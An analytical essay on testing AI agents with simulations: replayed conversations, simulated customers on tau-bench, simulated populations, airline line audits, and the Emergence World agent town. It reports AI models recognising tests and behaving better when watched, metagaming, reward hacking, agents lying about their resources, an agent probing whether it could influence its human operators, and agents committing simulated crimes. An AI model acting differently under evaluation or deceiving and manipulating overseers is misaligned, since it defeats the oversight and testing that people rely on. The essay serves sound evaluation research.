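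The simulation found a good candidate and a weakness to fix, though it did not forecast the size of the gain. That is enough to decide what to try next on a small group of customers. A claim that the agent will fail fewer than 1 customer in 100 would need forecasts as explicit as OpenAI's and a test of the bank's actual systems. Snowglobe replaces any tool that could change a customer's records, so it cannot reveal slow responses or changes that the real system fails to save.

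### Long tasks, rare failures and new abilities

OpenAI's forecasts cover one reply at a time. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not improve them much. But those were forecasts for chat, and an agent may take hundreds of steps. If an agent has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious mistake at each step, it has about a 26% chance of making at least one in 300 steps. The steps are not actually independent, because an early mistake can make later ones more likely, or the agent may notice and correct it. A forecast for the next reply does not predict which will happen. Nubank's simulated conversations lasted several turns, but none had more than eight messages from the customer, while about a tenth of the real ones had eight or more.

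Sample size also limits what either method can find. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. When a sample of n conversations contains no failures, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n. For 700,000 conversations, the limit is roughly 4 per million. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have more than 400 failures a day. For the 250 simulated conversations per version at Nubank, the limit is 1.2%.

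The limit for discovering a new kind of misbehaviour is higher, because someone has to recognise it. Assuming that their audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times, Williams and colleagues could rule out new types in GPT-5.4's real conversations only at rates above about 3 per 100,000. The main evidence that the audit works is that it found calculator hacking, which was fairly common, when applied afterwards to a simulation of GPT-5.1. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate to account for this. This could help with known dangers, but it requires some idea of which conversations are risky.

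Old conversations rarely test a new model's new abilities, because they contain the requests that people made of the old model. If a new model can manage a bank account for the first time, hardly any of the recorded openings will contain that request. A larger sample of the same records would not help. The FAA has a numerical rule for when a more powerful engine requires new flight data, but the OpenAI study offers no comparable rule for when a model has changed too much for old conversations to be a fair test.

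Both methods also treat each conversation as separate. Snowglobe's simulated conversations share no record, so one cannot affect another. If a hundred agents each promised a customer the day's last courier delivery, every conversation might pass its checks even though the bank could keep only one promise. OpenAI's replay has the same limitation because a new model's reply in one conversation cannot change the recorded opening of the next.

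## Language models in the place of people

Developers of customer-service agents routinely have language models play the customers, as Nubank did. A fixed list of questions can't show how an agent copes with a customer who forgets her order number or changes her mind halfway through, so the test needs a customer who can respond to the agent. Hiring people for this is slow and expensive, especially for a developer who changes the agent every week and has to test it again each time. Simulated users can take their place if they behave enough like real customers.

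### How tau-bench works

Many developers test such agents with tau-bench, a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. For each task, the simulated user receives an instruction that describes the customer, what the customer wants and what they will accept. The agent doesn't see this instruction, but it has the company's policies and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. When the conversation ends, a program checks the database and the agent's messages, and the agent passes only if the database matches the single correct result and the messages contain any information the task required.

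In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared how a person and OpenAI's GPT-4o played him. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. GPT-4o replied in complete, cheerful sentences and said it couldn't remember the order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

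### Comparing simulated customers with people

Zhou and colleagues ran all 165 tasks with human customers. They recruited 451 people in the United States, had three of them play each customer, and asked them to rate the agent afterwards. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so any difference in the results came from the customers.

The researchers summarised the comparison in the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four cover behaviour: how customers communicate, how much information they give and when, how they deal with uncertainty and ask questions, and how they react when something goes wrong. The other two measure whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated customers as with people, and whether both give it similar ratings.

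Each behaviour score is an average over several simple measures, such as the percentage of messages that contain a polite expression. The score for one measure is

score = 100 × 2 × the smaller value ÷ (simulator's value + people's value).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its score for politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6. For very short messages, of three words or fewer, GPT-4o's rate was 1.0% and people's was 29.0%, which gives a score of 6.7. Because the score depends on the ratio between the two rates, a simulator that does something twice or half as often as people gets 66.7, whether the behaviour is common or rare.

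To compare the agent's success rates, the researchers sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels and measured the gap within each level. With GPT-4o as the customer, the average gap was 9.6 percentage points, which gives a score of 90.4. The table shows all six scores for four of the simulators and for groups of people compared with one another.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
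|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 31.5 | 38.4 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 84.4 | 73.5 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 56.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 72.4 | 43.6 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 68.8 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 71.2 | 61.9 |

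DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 models. A more capable model doesn't always simulate a customer better. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while its far more capable successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 61.7.

The overall index can also be a poor guide to choosing a simulator. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a much lower index than GPT-5.1, but the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people was half as large for Gemini. Someone who wants to estimate success rates should compare simulators on that measure and ignore the average, much as an airline should look at the simulator features that a particular lesson needs.

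### Customers who are too easy to help

The agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing 77.8% with the most favourable one. A developer who relied on that simulator would expect the agent to fail about 22% of its tasks, but it failed about 36% with people.

Zhou and colleagues blame this on simulated users being too cooperative. These users tend to supply names, order numbers and dates at the start, and when the agent makes a mistake, they often suggest another approach instead of complaining as a person would. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it directly. They identified reactions to errors by searching all the messages for certain words, without checking that the agent had just made an error. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specially to imitate users or human conversation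 than it did with people, apparently because those models followed their role instructions poorly.

Telling a simulator to be more difficult didn't solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and the gap in the agent's success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

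The database check also has problems. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. Neither people nor the check is always right. A customer may be delighted with a refund that the shop's policy forbids, or annoyed when the agent correctly refuses one and passes the check. A shop needs to know both whether the agent followed its policy and whether the customer was satisfied.

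The human reference data are also less reliable than a flight-test recording. The participants were only pretending to have a faulty air purifier. The researchers also used a language model to screen out conversations in which people played their roles badly. In a trial of 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject confused or careless customers, the remaining ones were easier to help than real customers.

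### Which model, and which people

An agent's results can change when a developer switches the model that plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran the retail tasks with four simulated users. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 playing the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers often report smaller differences as progress between two versions of an agent.

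The team then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The levels were based on how often the agent had passed each task in five earlier runs with a simulated user, from never for the hardest to every time for the easiest. For American participants, the calibration error, the average gap across the levels between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users, was 15.1 points.

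A developer who looked only at the overall average would have missed most of this error. The simulated success rate across the six levels was 50% by design, and the rate with Americans was 45.2%, about 5 points lower. The difference was this small because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but in only 39.0% of those it had passed three times out of five.

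Some of the error probably comes from how the team sorted the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five has about a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row. The team would then put that task in the hardest group, and the agent would seem to do surprisingly well on it with people. Five more simulated runs would have shown how much of the gap was due to chance.

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, and the calibration error was 11.7 points. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time and the error was 20.3 points. Chance in the sorting can't explain these differences, because the simulated results were the same for every group. The difference in success remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It was widest among people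 aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. A shop that tested its agent only on simulated customers would not learn that the agent served some real customers much worse than others.

Conversations with simulated users also fail for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged the agent alone responsible for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. People more often caused the failure themselves, by misunderstanding something or leaving part of the task undone. A developer who fixed every fault found with simulated users could still have an agent that is bad at noticing when a customer is confused.

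### From customers to populations

Some researchers use language models to simulate a whole population, rather than one customer in a single conversation, to study how rumours spread or how voters respond to a policy. Social scientists have simulated populations since the 1970s with agent-based models, in which simulated people follow simple rules. Critics have long complained that these rules reflect the modeller's assumptions more than human behaviour.

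Using language models makes simulated people much more lifelike but does not necessarily make the simulation more accurate. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used language models this way in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). Fifteen were validated only by subjective checks, and 22 used such checks as their only main method. Typically, researchers asked people or another language model whether the agents seemed human, or noted that the outcome resembled a familiar pattern, such as an echo chamber, without measuring how closely. Most of the studies relied on a single run.

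This test of "believability" is weaker than the subjective testing of flight simulators, because a pilot who assesses a simulator has normally flown the aircraft or a similar one, while an online worker who rates the residents of a virtual town has no actual town to compare them with. Larooij and Törnberg also point out that simulated people are measurably wordier and more polite than real ones, even where human judges can't tell them apart.

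Comparing a simulation with real data helps only if the data are about the behavior being studied. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new ranking algorithm would make a social network's users angrier. The simulation needs to match real data on when users reply, to whom, and how that changes with what the algorithm shows them. Whether the simulated posts read like real posts matters much less. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* adds that a simulation consisting only of agents exchanging messages may be unable to represent how the algorithm changes replies, because the algorithm isn't in it.

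A simulation can produce the right result for the wrong reasons. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, borrow an example from the philosophy of science: two sticks with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. The sticks wouldn't help predict which multiplication problems a tired schoolchild gets wrong. Similarly, a language model may reproduce a known social pattern because descriptions of it were in the training data, and so be little help in predicting what would happen under a rule nobody has tried.

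### Robustness audits

One easy check is to change something that shouldn't affect the result and see whether it does. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, did this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. They told the agents to be strategic and maximise their own score, and wrote these instructions as a paragraph, a list or a table. Switching between two of these formats changed the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by 1 point with another leading model.

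A researcher who had used only one format with GPT-5.2 could have published an effect of layout as a finding about cooperation. Ye and colleagues therefore want the amount of checking to depend on the claim. If a simulation is used only to suggest a hypothesis, its results need to hold when the prompt, model and random starting point change. A simulation used to explain why something happens needs broader checks, including of the agents' memory and the rules of interaction, and one used to recommend a policy needs the most checking.

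This is a sensible minimum, but a robust result can still be wrong. Most of the general-purpose simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study made the agent look better than it was, so a developer who found that several of them agreed would have become more confident in an inflated result. An audit can expose a fragile result without human data, but developers need human data to show that a robust result is right.

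### The best results so far

The strongest evidence for simulated people comes from giving the model much more information about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The researchers then used a language model to predict each person's answers.

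| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, race, politics and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The repeat of the survey is a good yardstick, because a model should not be expected to predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do. Predictions based on the interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. Predictions based on demographic facts closed about a twentieth. This is a problem for the many simulations that describe each person in a line or two, such as "a 45-year-old conservative woman from Ohio". *AI Awareness* (2025) and others repeat an older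 figure of 85%, which comes from the first version of the study and expresses accuracy as a share of people's own consistency. The equivalent figure for the interviews is now 87%.

Other researchers had meanwhile reported that simulated populations distort statistics systematically. For instance, their members resemble one another too much, and their opinions follow party lines too closely. Park and colleagues tested for eight such distortions in the current version of their study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The richer information roughly halved seven of them but eliminated none. The eighth concerns games played for real money, in which the simulated people made more calculated choices than the participants did. The interviews did not improve predictions in these games, and guessing the average choice for everyone worked about as well.

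Simulated people also reacted too strongly in experiments. Across five published studies, the typical effect was 8.2 times as large as among real participants when the model had only demographic facts, and 4.9 times as large when it had interviews and surveys. The sample size an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned an experiment from the better simulation would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed. The simulation got the relative sizes of the five effects nearly right, with a correlation of 0.92, but five experiments are too few for that correlation to be reliable.

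*ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecast of how a whole population would vote in the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026, which took place after the models' training data ended. The researchers used census records to build 60 simulated voters for each of the 73 constituencies. On average, the simulation gave 9.05% of a constituency's vote to the wrong parties, compared with 16.90% when they shuffled the same voters among constituencies.

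This shows that it matters who the simulated voters are, but not that the forecast was good, because shuffled voters are a weak baseline. A fairer baseline would be the previous election's result or an ordinary opinion poll, just as OpenAI had to compare its forecasts with the assumption that nothing would change. An error of 9 points would also be enough to get the winner wrong in many constituencies.

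Records of what people have done may be a better basis for simulating them than descriptions of them. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, had small language models predict how particular users would reply to a post. The models did better when given the user's earlier replies than when given a biography written from those replies, but they were still far from reproducing individuals. One user had replied "LOL" to news of the hottest month on record, while a model that had seen that user's history produced a sarcastic sentence about make-believe. Further training brought the length of the Luxembourgish replies closer to that of the real ones but made their meaning less accurate. For the returns desk, this suggests building practice customers from last March's conversations, with permission, rather than inventing a paragraph about each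 one.

### Ranking, rates and forecasts

Ranking candidate agents is the most defensible use of a simulator, because one that inflates every agent's score equally still puts them in the right order. But some agents benefit more than others from easy customers, which can reverse their order. Suppose agent A succeeds with 80% of clear customers and 60% of vague ones, and agent B with 76% and 70%. If 90% of the simulated customers are clear, A succeeds with 78% of them and B with 75.4%. If only half of the real customers are clear, A succeeds with 70% and B with 73%.

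Neither tau-bench study can show how often this happens, because each tested only one agent with people. Nubank's comparison offers only a little support, since it covered four versions of an agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order. That would be enough to rule out weak agents with limited human testing, but not to choose between two whose scores differ by only a few points.

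Simulated users alone are not good enough for estimating absolute rates. The choice of simulator changed the success rate by 9 points in one study, and the most favourable simulator overstated the rate by 14 points in the other. Errors of that size are far too large to support a claim that an agent will wrongly refund fewer than 1 customer in 100. A developer could measure the error with a sample of real customers and correct for it, but the correction might not hold for a new agent, or for customers who speak differently from the sample.

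Forecasts of how a population will respond have the weakest support. Simulations built on long interviews can fill in missing survey answers with useful accuracy, and they may help a researcher decide which of several messages to try first. But they exaggerate how strongly people react, and the interviews have not made them better at predicting choices that involve money. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which the simulated people also influence one another. Twelve used comparison with human data as a main check, but such comparisons often covered features like writing style, which matter little to a forecast. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026) still called the methods for validating such simulations "nascent". A government that wanted to know how a town would respond to a new epidemic rule could use a simulation to find questions to ask, but it would still have to ask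 the town's residents.

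## AI agents that recognise a test

Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent may behave differently if it infers that its customers and refunds are not real. Even if a practice returns desk matches the real one in every respect the shop has measured, the agent may therefore treat real customers differently from the invented ones. Airlines have a similar problem with pilots and have partly solved it.

### Pilots on ordinary flights

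In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its crews were using what they had learned on a new course in crew resource management, which covers sharing work, speaking up and checking each other in the cockpit. Klinect, Murray and colleagues explain in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (2003) that the airline's only evidence came from simulator sessions and line checks, in which an examiner assesses a crew on a scheduled flight. Many managers thought this evidence was good at revealing a lack of skill but poor at showing how crews normally worked together. Trained observers then sat in on 480 ordinary Delta flights, according to Flight Safety Digest's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005).

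Other airlines adopted the method. ICAO reported in *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002) that audits at more than ten of them showed crews' actual teamwork to be quite different from how a typical training department pictured it. ICAO attributes the difference to crews having to balance safety against the schedule on a normal day. A simulator session has no schedule to keep, so crews there fly "by the book".

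*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) gives figures from more than 20,000 observed flights at over 70 airlines. On 49% of the flights, observers recorded at least one deliberate deviation from procedure, such as doing a checklist from memory. In one case, a controller told a Boeing 777 crew to hold 160 knots on approach, and the captain told the first officer to ignore the instruction without informing the controller. Crews made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors on flights with no deliberate deviations, 3.9 on flights with one, and 7.5 on flights with two or more.

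Werfelman gives no matching figures for line checks, so these data can't show how much an examiner's presence changes how crews behave. But the FAA notes in *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) that pilots' shortcuts rarely appear in line checks. The audited crews also knew someone was watching, so 49% is probably too low for flights without an observer.

Captains who do a checklist from memory usually know how to read it aloud, and will do so for an examiner. The line check then accurately measures their ability but misrepresents their usual behaviour. Psychologists call these maximum and typical performance, and the two are only moderately correlated across many jobs.

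Airlines try to make audits reflect usual behaviour by removing crews' reasons to act differently when observed. Observers record no names, dates or flight numbers, and most are ordinary pilots from the same airline. Any crew may refuse to be observed, and management and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the results for discipline. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Factors Affecting LOSA Data Quality*, surveyed 122 pilots at a South Korean airline. Nearly all strongly agreed that they would fly more like they usually do if the observer had never been a manager or examiner. This is only the pilots' prediction of their own behaviour, but it supports the airlines' choice of ordinary pilots as observers.

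### Three measurements for a model

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test. The term covers whether the model can tell a test from real use when asked, whether it mentions a test unprompted, and whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. Researchers have to measure these separately.

The shop could give its returns agent 100 transcripts, half from each desk, and ask it to sort them. The agent might sort them perfectly but never think about the question while working. The shop could also search the agent's written reasoning for remarks such as "these order numbers look invented". To find out whether recognition matters, the shop would have to compare the agent's wrong refunds when it recognises the test and when it doesn't, keeping everything else the same.

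In the OpenAI study that replayed real conversations, Williams and colleagues measured the first two and a related behaviour, "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work. They collected GPT-5.2's work from real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations, and traditional tests set up much like those in OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its new models. The tests covered dishonesty, cheating, coding and mathematics. A separate run of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as a test or real use. Other runs searched the model's reasoning for metagaming and for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

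| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Unprompted mention of an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

All three rates for the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones. The classifier therefore labelled at most about 14% of the replays as tests. It recognised private tests as easily as public ones, so the model's memory of published tests can't be the whole explanation. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

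Unlike the model at work, the classifier saw the whole transcript and knew what to look for. The figure of 98.9% or more therefore shows that the transcripts contained clues, but not that the model noticed them while working. Unprompted mentions were far rarer than correct classifications, even in the alignment tests, but they can understate how much a model notices, because it may notice something without mentioning it.

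The comparison also favoured the replays, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the openings contain an older model's replies, and a new model might detect that their style differs from its own.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model may mention that it is being tested and then behave well for some other reason. A request for help with making nerve gas looks like a test, for example, but any well-trained model should refuse it anyway. Researchers therefore try to directly change the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes too.

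Researchers can test how recognising a test affects an agent's behaviour by editing its reasoning. Schoen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, and found that models acted covertly less often when their reasoning included recognition of a test than when it did not. The result concerns particular models and one kind of misbehaviour, so a developer can't use it to correct the test results of another agent.

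Another way is activation steering, in which researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies recognising a test, then strengthen or weaken it while the model works. In several studies, this changed both how often models mentioned tests and how safely they behaved. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the same pattern may also affect refusals directly, so a change in behaviour may not result from a change in test recognition. When the researchers adjusted individual neurons, they recovered some of the refusals lost through steering, while the model still mentioned tests less often. At least some of the change in behaviour therefore probably came from the steering itself. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning by Devbunova (2026) that what looks like recognition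 of a test may partly be a response to the prompt's format, so researchers should combine several kinds of measurement.

Models may also behave well in tests because they have learned to please people. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models trained to be more sycophantic (eager to meet people's expectations) also seemed better at spotting signs of a test. In a small open model, steering towards sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering towards scheming, the secret pursuit of the model's own goals. This makes it harder to infer a model's motive from its evaluation awareness. The motive matters less for a forecast, because a test that changes a model's behaviour gives a misleading rate for that behaviour whatever the motive.

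*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. The decision was sensible, since a low count of misbehaviour means little if nobody knows how much the model's awareness of the test reduced it.

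### What gives a simulation away

In the OpenAI study, the classifier's reasoning mostly cited the format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A practice returns desk could avoid these clues and still look artificial because its records lack a history, for example if all 500 customers opened their accounts on the same day and none has an old complaint. High-stakes events can also happen implausibly close together. Real customers sometimes offer bribes, and real colleagues sometimes leave confidential files open, but an agent that encounters both in its first ten minutes has reason to suspect a test.

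A simulated town is much easier to recognise as a test, because it has to remain convincing for weeks, wherever an agent looks. In Emergence World, Emergence AI's simulated town, the agents receive New York's actual weather and live news. But they also have to earn "energy" to survive, and they have a tool for committing arson, which an agent in a real job would not be given.

An agent is more likely to recognise the test when there are more agents and the test runs longer. If each of ten agents had an independent 1% chance per day of concluding that the town was artificial, there would be about a 78% chance that at least one did so within 15 days. That agent could record the idea in its diary and tell the others, so the chances would not stay independent for long.

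Emergence AI reports that some agents recognised that other "worlds" existed and tried to interact with them. One agent, Mira, began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects and tested whether posts on the town's billboard could influence them. The company doesn't say how often this happened or whether these agents otherwise behaved differently from the rest, and it makes no causal claims about the models. Its examples show that agents can notice the limits of a simulated town, but they don't show that the agents would have voted or stolen differently in a real one.

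The direction of any effect is also unclear. An agent that thinks it is in a safety test may behave better than usual, while one that thinks it is in a game may behave worse, since stealing in a game harms nobody. A tester who knows only that the agents recognised the simulation as artificial can't tell whether the town's crime rate is too low or too high.

### Whether realism solves the problem

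OpenAI's replays show that a more realistic simulation can make detection far less common. But even rare detection may distort the results if it happens in many of the cases where the model would otherwise misbehave. Suppose a model would misbehave in 20 of 100,000 real conversations, and recognises the simulation in only 100 of 100,000 replays. Risky requests are the most likely to look like tests, so those 100 replays might include 15 in which the model would otherwise have misbehaved. If it behaves well in all 15, the simulation shows 5 cases of misbehaviour instead of 20, and the forecast is four times too low even though the model recognised the simulation only 0.1% of the time.

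The measured rate may also understate awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tracks a marker in the output of a specially prepared model. The marker became more common when the model was told that the task was an evaluation and almost disappeared when it was told otherwise. Telling the model it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a model already in use. A search of the model's reasoning for remarks about tests could miss a response like this entirely.

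Realism is hardest to achieve in tests for the most serious failures. Replayed conversations look ordinary because nearly all of them are, but a developer who wants to know what an agent would do if it found evidence of a crime, or if someone was about to shut it down, has to stage the situation. Such events are rare, so their appearance is a clue that the situation is a test. In OpenAI's two groups of alignment tests, the model engaged in metagaming in 62% and 76% of samples.

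How much recognition matters depends on what the test is for. Pilots in a Level D simulator always know they are in a simulator, but the session can still show whether they can land with a failed engine. Likewise, a test can show that an agent can issue a refund, even if the agent knows that the customer is invented. Recognition is a much greater problem when the shop wants to know whether the agent will skip the policy check on a busy afternoon, because the test then has to show what the agent usually does.

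The most direct check is to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, as Williams and colleagues did with their forecasts. Their forecast errors, which were mostly no larger than a factor of 5, include any effect of recognising the test. For common kinds of misbehaviour in chat, that effect therefore can't usually have been enormous, unless another error cancelled it. The comparison is much less informative about failures too rare to count, or about agents that work for weeks.

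For those, developers could copy the airlines and regularly sample ordinary work after release. But an airline can get pilots to behave more naturally in an audit by promising that nothing an observer records will be used against them. There is no obvious equivalent for an AI agent, because a developer that finds misbehaviour will normally want to retrain the model.

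## What simulated societies of AI agents have shown

Researchers who want to see how AI agents behave together over weeks mostly have to build a world for them. The simulated town Emergence World ran for 15 days in spring 2026. Project Sid, an earlier simulation in the game Minecraft, ran for four hours.

### How the town works

The agents take turns. At the start of each turn, the software writes a prompt from a database that records the state of the town. The prompt includes the agent's role and personality, the time and weather, the other residents' locations, the agent's memories, and its remaining energy and money. The agent then chooses a tool, for example to walk to the library, speak to a neighbour or vote on a law. The software checks that the agent may use the tool at that moment, carries out the action and updates the database. An agent can do several things in one turn, and the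 other agents see the results on their own turns.

The language model keeps no memory between turns, so all information about an agent's past has to come from the database. Emergence AI gives each agent a dated log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships. If a neighbour burns down an agent's house on Monday, the fire can affect how the agent treats that neighbour on Friday only if those records still include the fire or a summary of it.

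Ten agents live in the town, which has more than 40 locations and more than 120 tools. Each agent starts with three credits, which it needs to recharge its energy, and dies if its energy runs out. Every few days, the agents compete for more credits by presenting their achievements to one another. Proposals at the town hall can change the constitution, create a tool or remove an agent, and they pass with 70% support. One agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

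### Results with different models

Emergence AI ran five copies of the town with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In four, every agent ran on the same model, and in the fifth, the agents ran on a mixture of models. The company announced these results.

| Model | Recorded crimes | Residents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) |
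| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The crime totals are hard to compare because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. The Gemini town had almost four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but both had about 46 a day. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, but they also never voted and didn't do what they needed to do to stay alive.

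The crime count also covers only acts that have their own tool, such as punching, stealing and arson. To measure dishonesty, Emergence AI had a language model flag possible lies and then checked them against the town's records. The Claude town, which had no crime, had the most confirmed lies, with 18, compared with 12 in the mixed town, 5 in the Gemini town and 4 in the Grok town. Typically, a Claude agent that still had credits told its neighbours that it had none and would soon shut down. The same lie told to five neighbours counted as five lies, and the Claude agents had far longer to lie than the Grok agents.

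A check against the records confirmed only 12 of the 28 suspected lies in the mixed town. Some of the others were truthful complaints about thefts and fires that the language model had mistaken for lies.

### Claude agents in the mixed town

Claude agents committed crimes only in the mixed town. Emergence AI suggests in its announcement that this is because a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from the agents around it. If so, a developer could not rely on testing an agent alone or only with copies of that agent.

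The evidence is one episode in the mixed town, which had two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely. Lovely committed no crimes, but on the tenth day Kade threatened an agent named Flora once and stole from it twice. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had twice burned down Kade's home and twice burned the library. These three acts were Kade's only crimes and made up 0.04% of the two Claude agents' 8,168 actions.

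This looks more like retaliation than the adoption of local customs. Nobody burned houses in the Claude town, so its residents never faced the same provocation. A test of a single agent with a staged fire might have had the same result. Chance could also have played a part. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town. An agent that averaged one outburst every 4,122 actions would have none in 1,826 actions about 64% of the time. The other nine residents of the Claude town also committed no crimes, which makes chance a weaker explanation, but this doesn't separate the effect of living among agents that commit crimes from the effect of being attacked.

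Mixing the models coincided with a much larger change in the opposite direction. Crimes fell from 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, and from 5.3% to 4.2% of the Gemini agents' actions. The two Claude agents also behaved better in the mixed town by one measure, as they told no confirmed lies there.

Emergence AI thinks more peaceful neighbours may have restrained the Grok agents. But Grok agents filled all ten roles in the Grok town and only three particular roles in the mixed town. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the mixed town's crimes, so its figures depend heavily on them. Measuring the effect of mixing would require changing one resident's model at a time, keeping its role the same, and repeating the whole run many times.

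### How much depends on the rules

Emergence AI takes its figures from one "representative" run of each town and makes no causal claims about the models. It says that other runs had similar overall outcomes but doesn't report how much the numbers varied. Its announcement counts 352 crimes in the mixed town and its paper counts 237, and neither explains the difference. The models were mostly cheap, fast versions, and their developers have since released better ones. Emergence AI says explicitly in the paper that it doesn't rank models, but Angelo (2026) does so in the headline *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*.

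The company also has a commercial interest. According to Verdict, it builds AI agents for businesses and systems to coordinate those agents, and its announcement ends with a call for "formally verified safety architectures". But it has published its prompts and logs, which show how strongly the town's design could have influenced the crime rate.

Every agent's prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, and adds that physical violence is a crime. The arson tool comes with advice to use it only if "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". An agent could reasonably take this as an invitation to play a part, even if it had not otherwise recognised that the town was artificial. One resident, Anchor, has the job of creating "productive conflict", by physical confrontation if necessary. Residents could report crimes at the police station, but nothing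 happened to the offenders.

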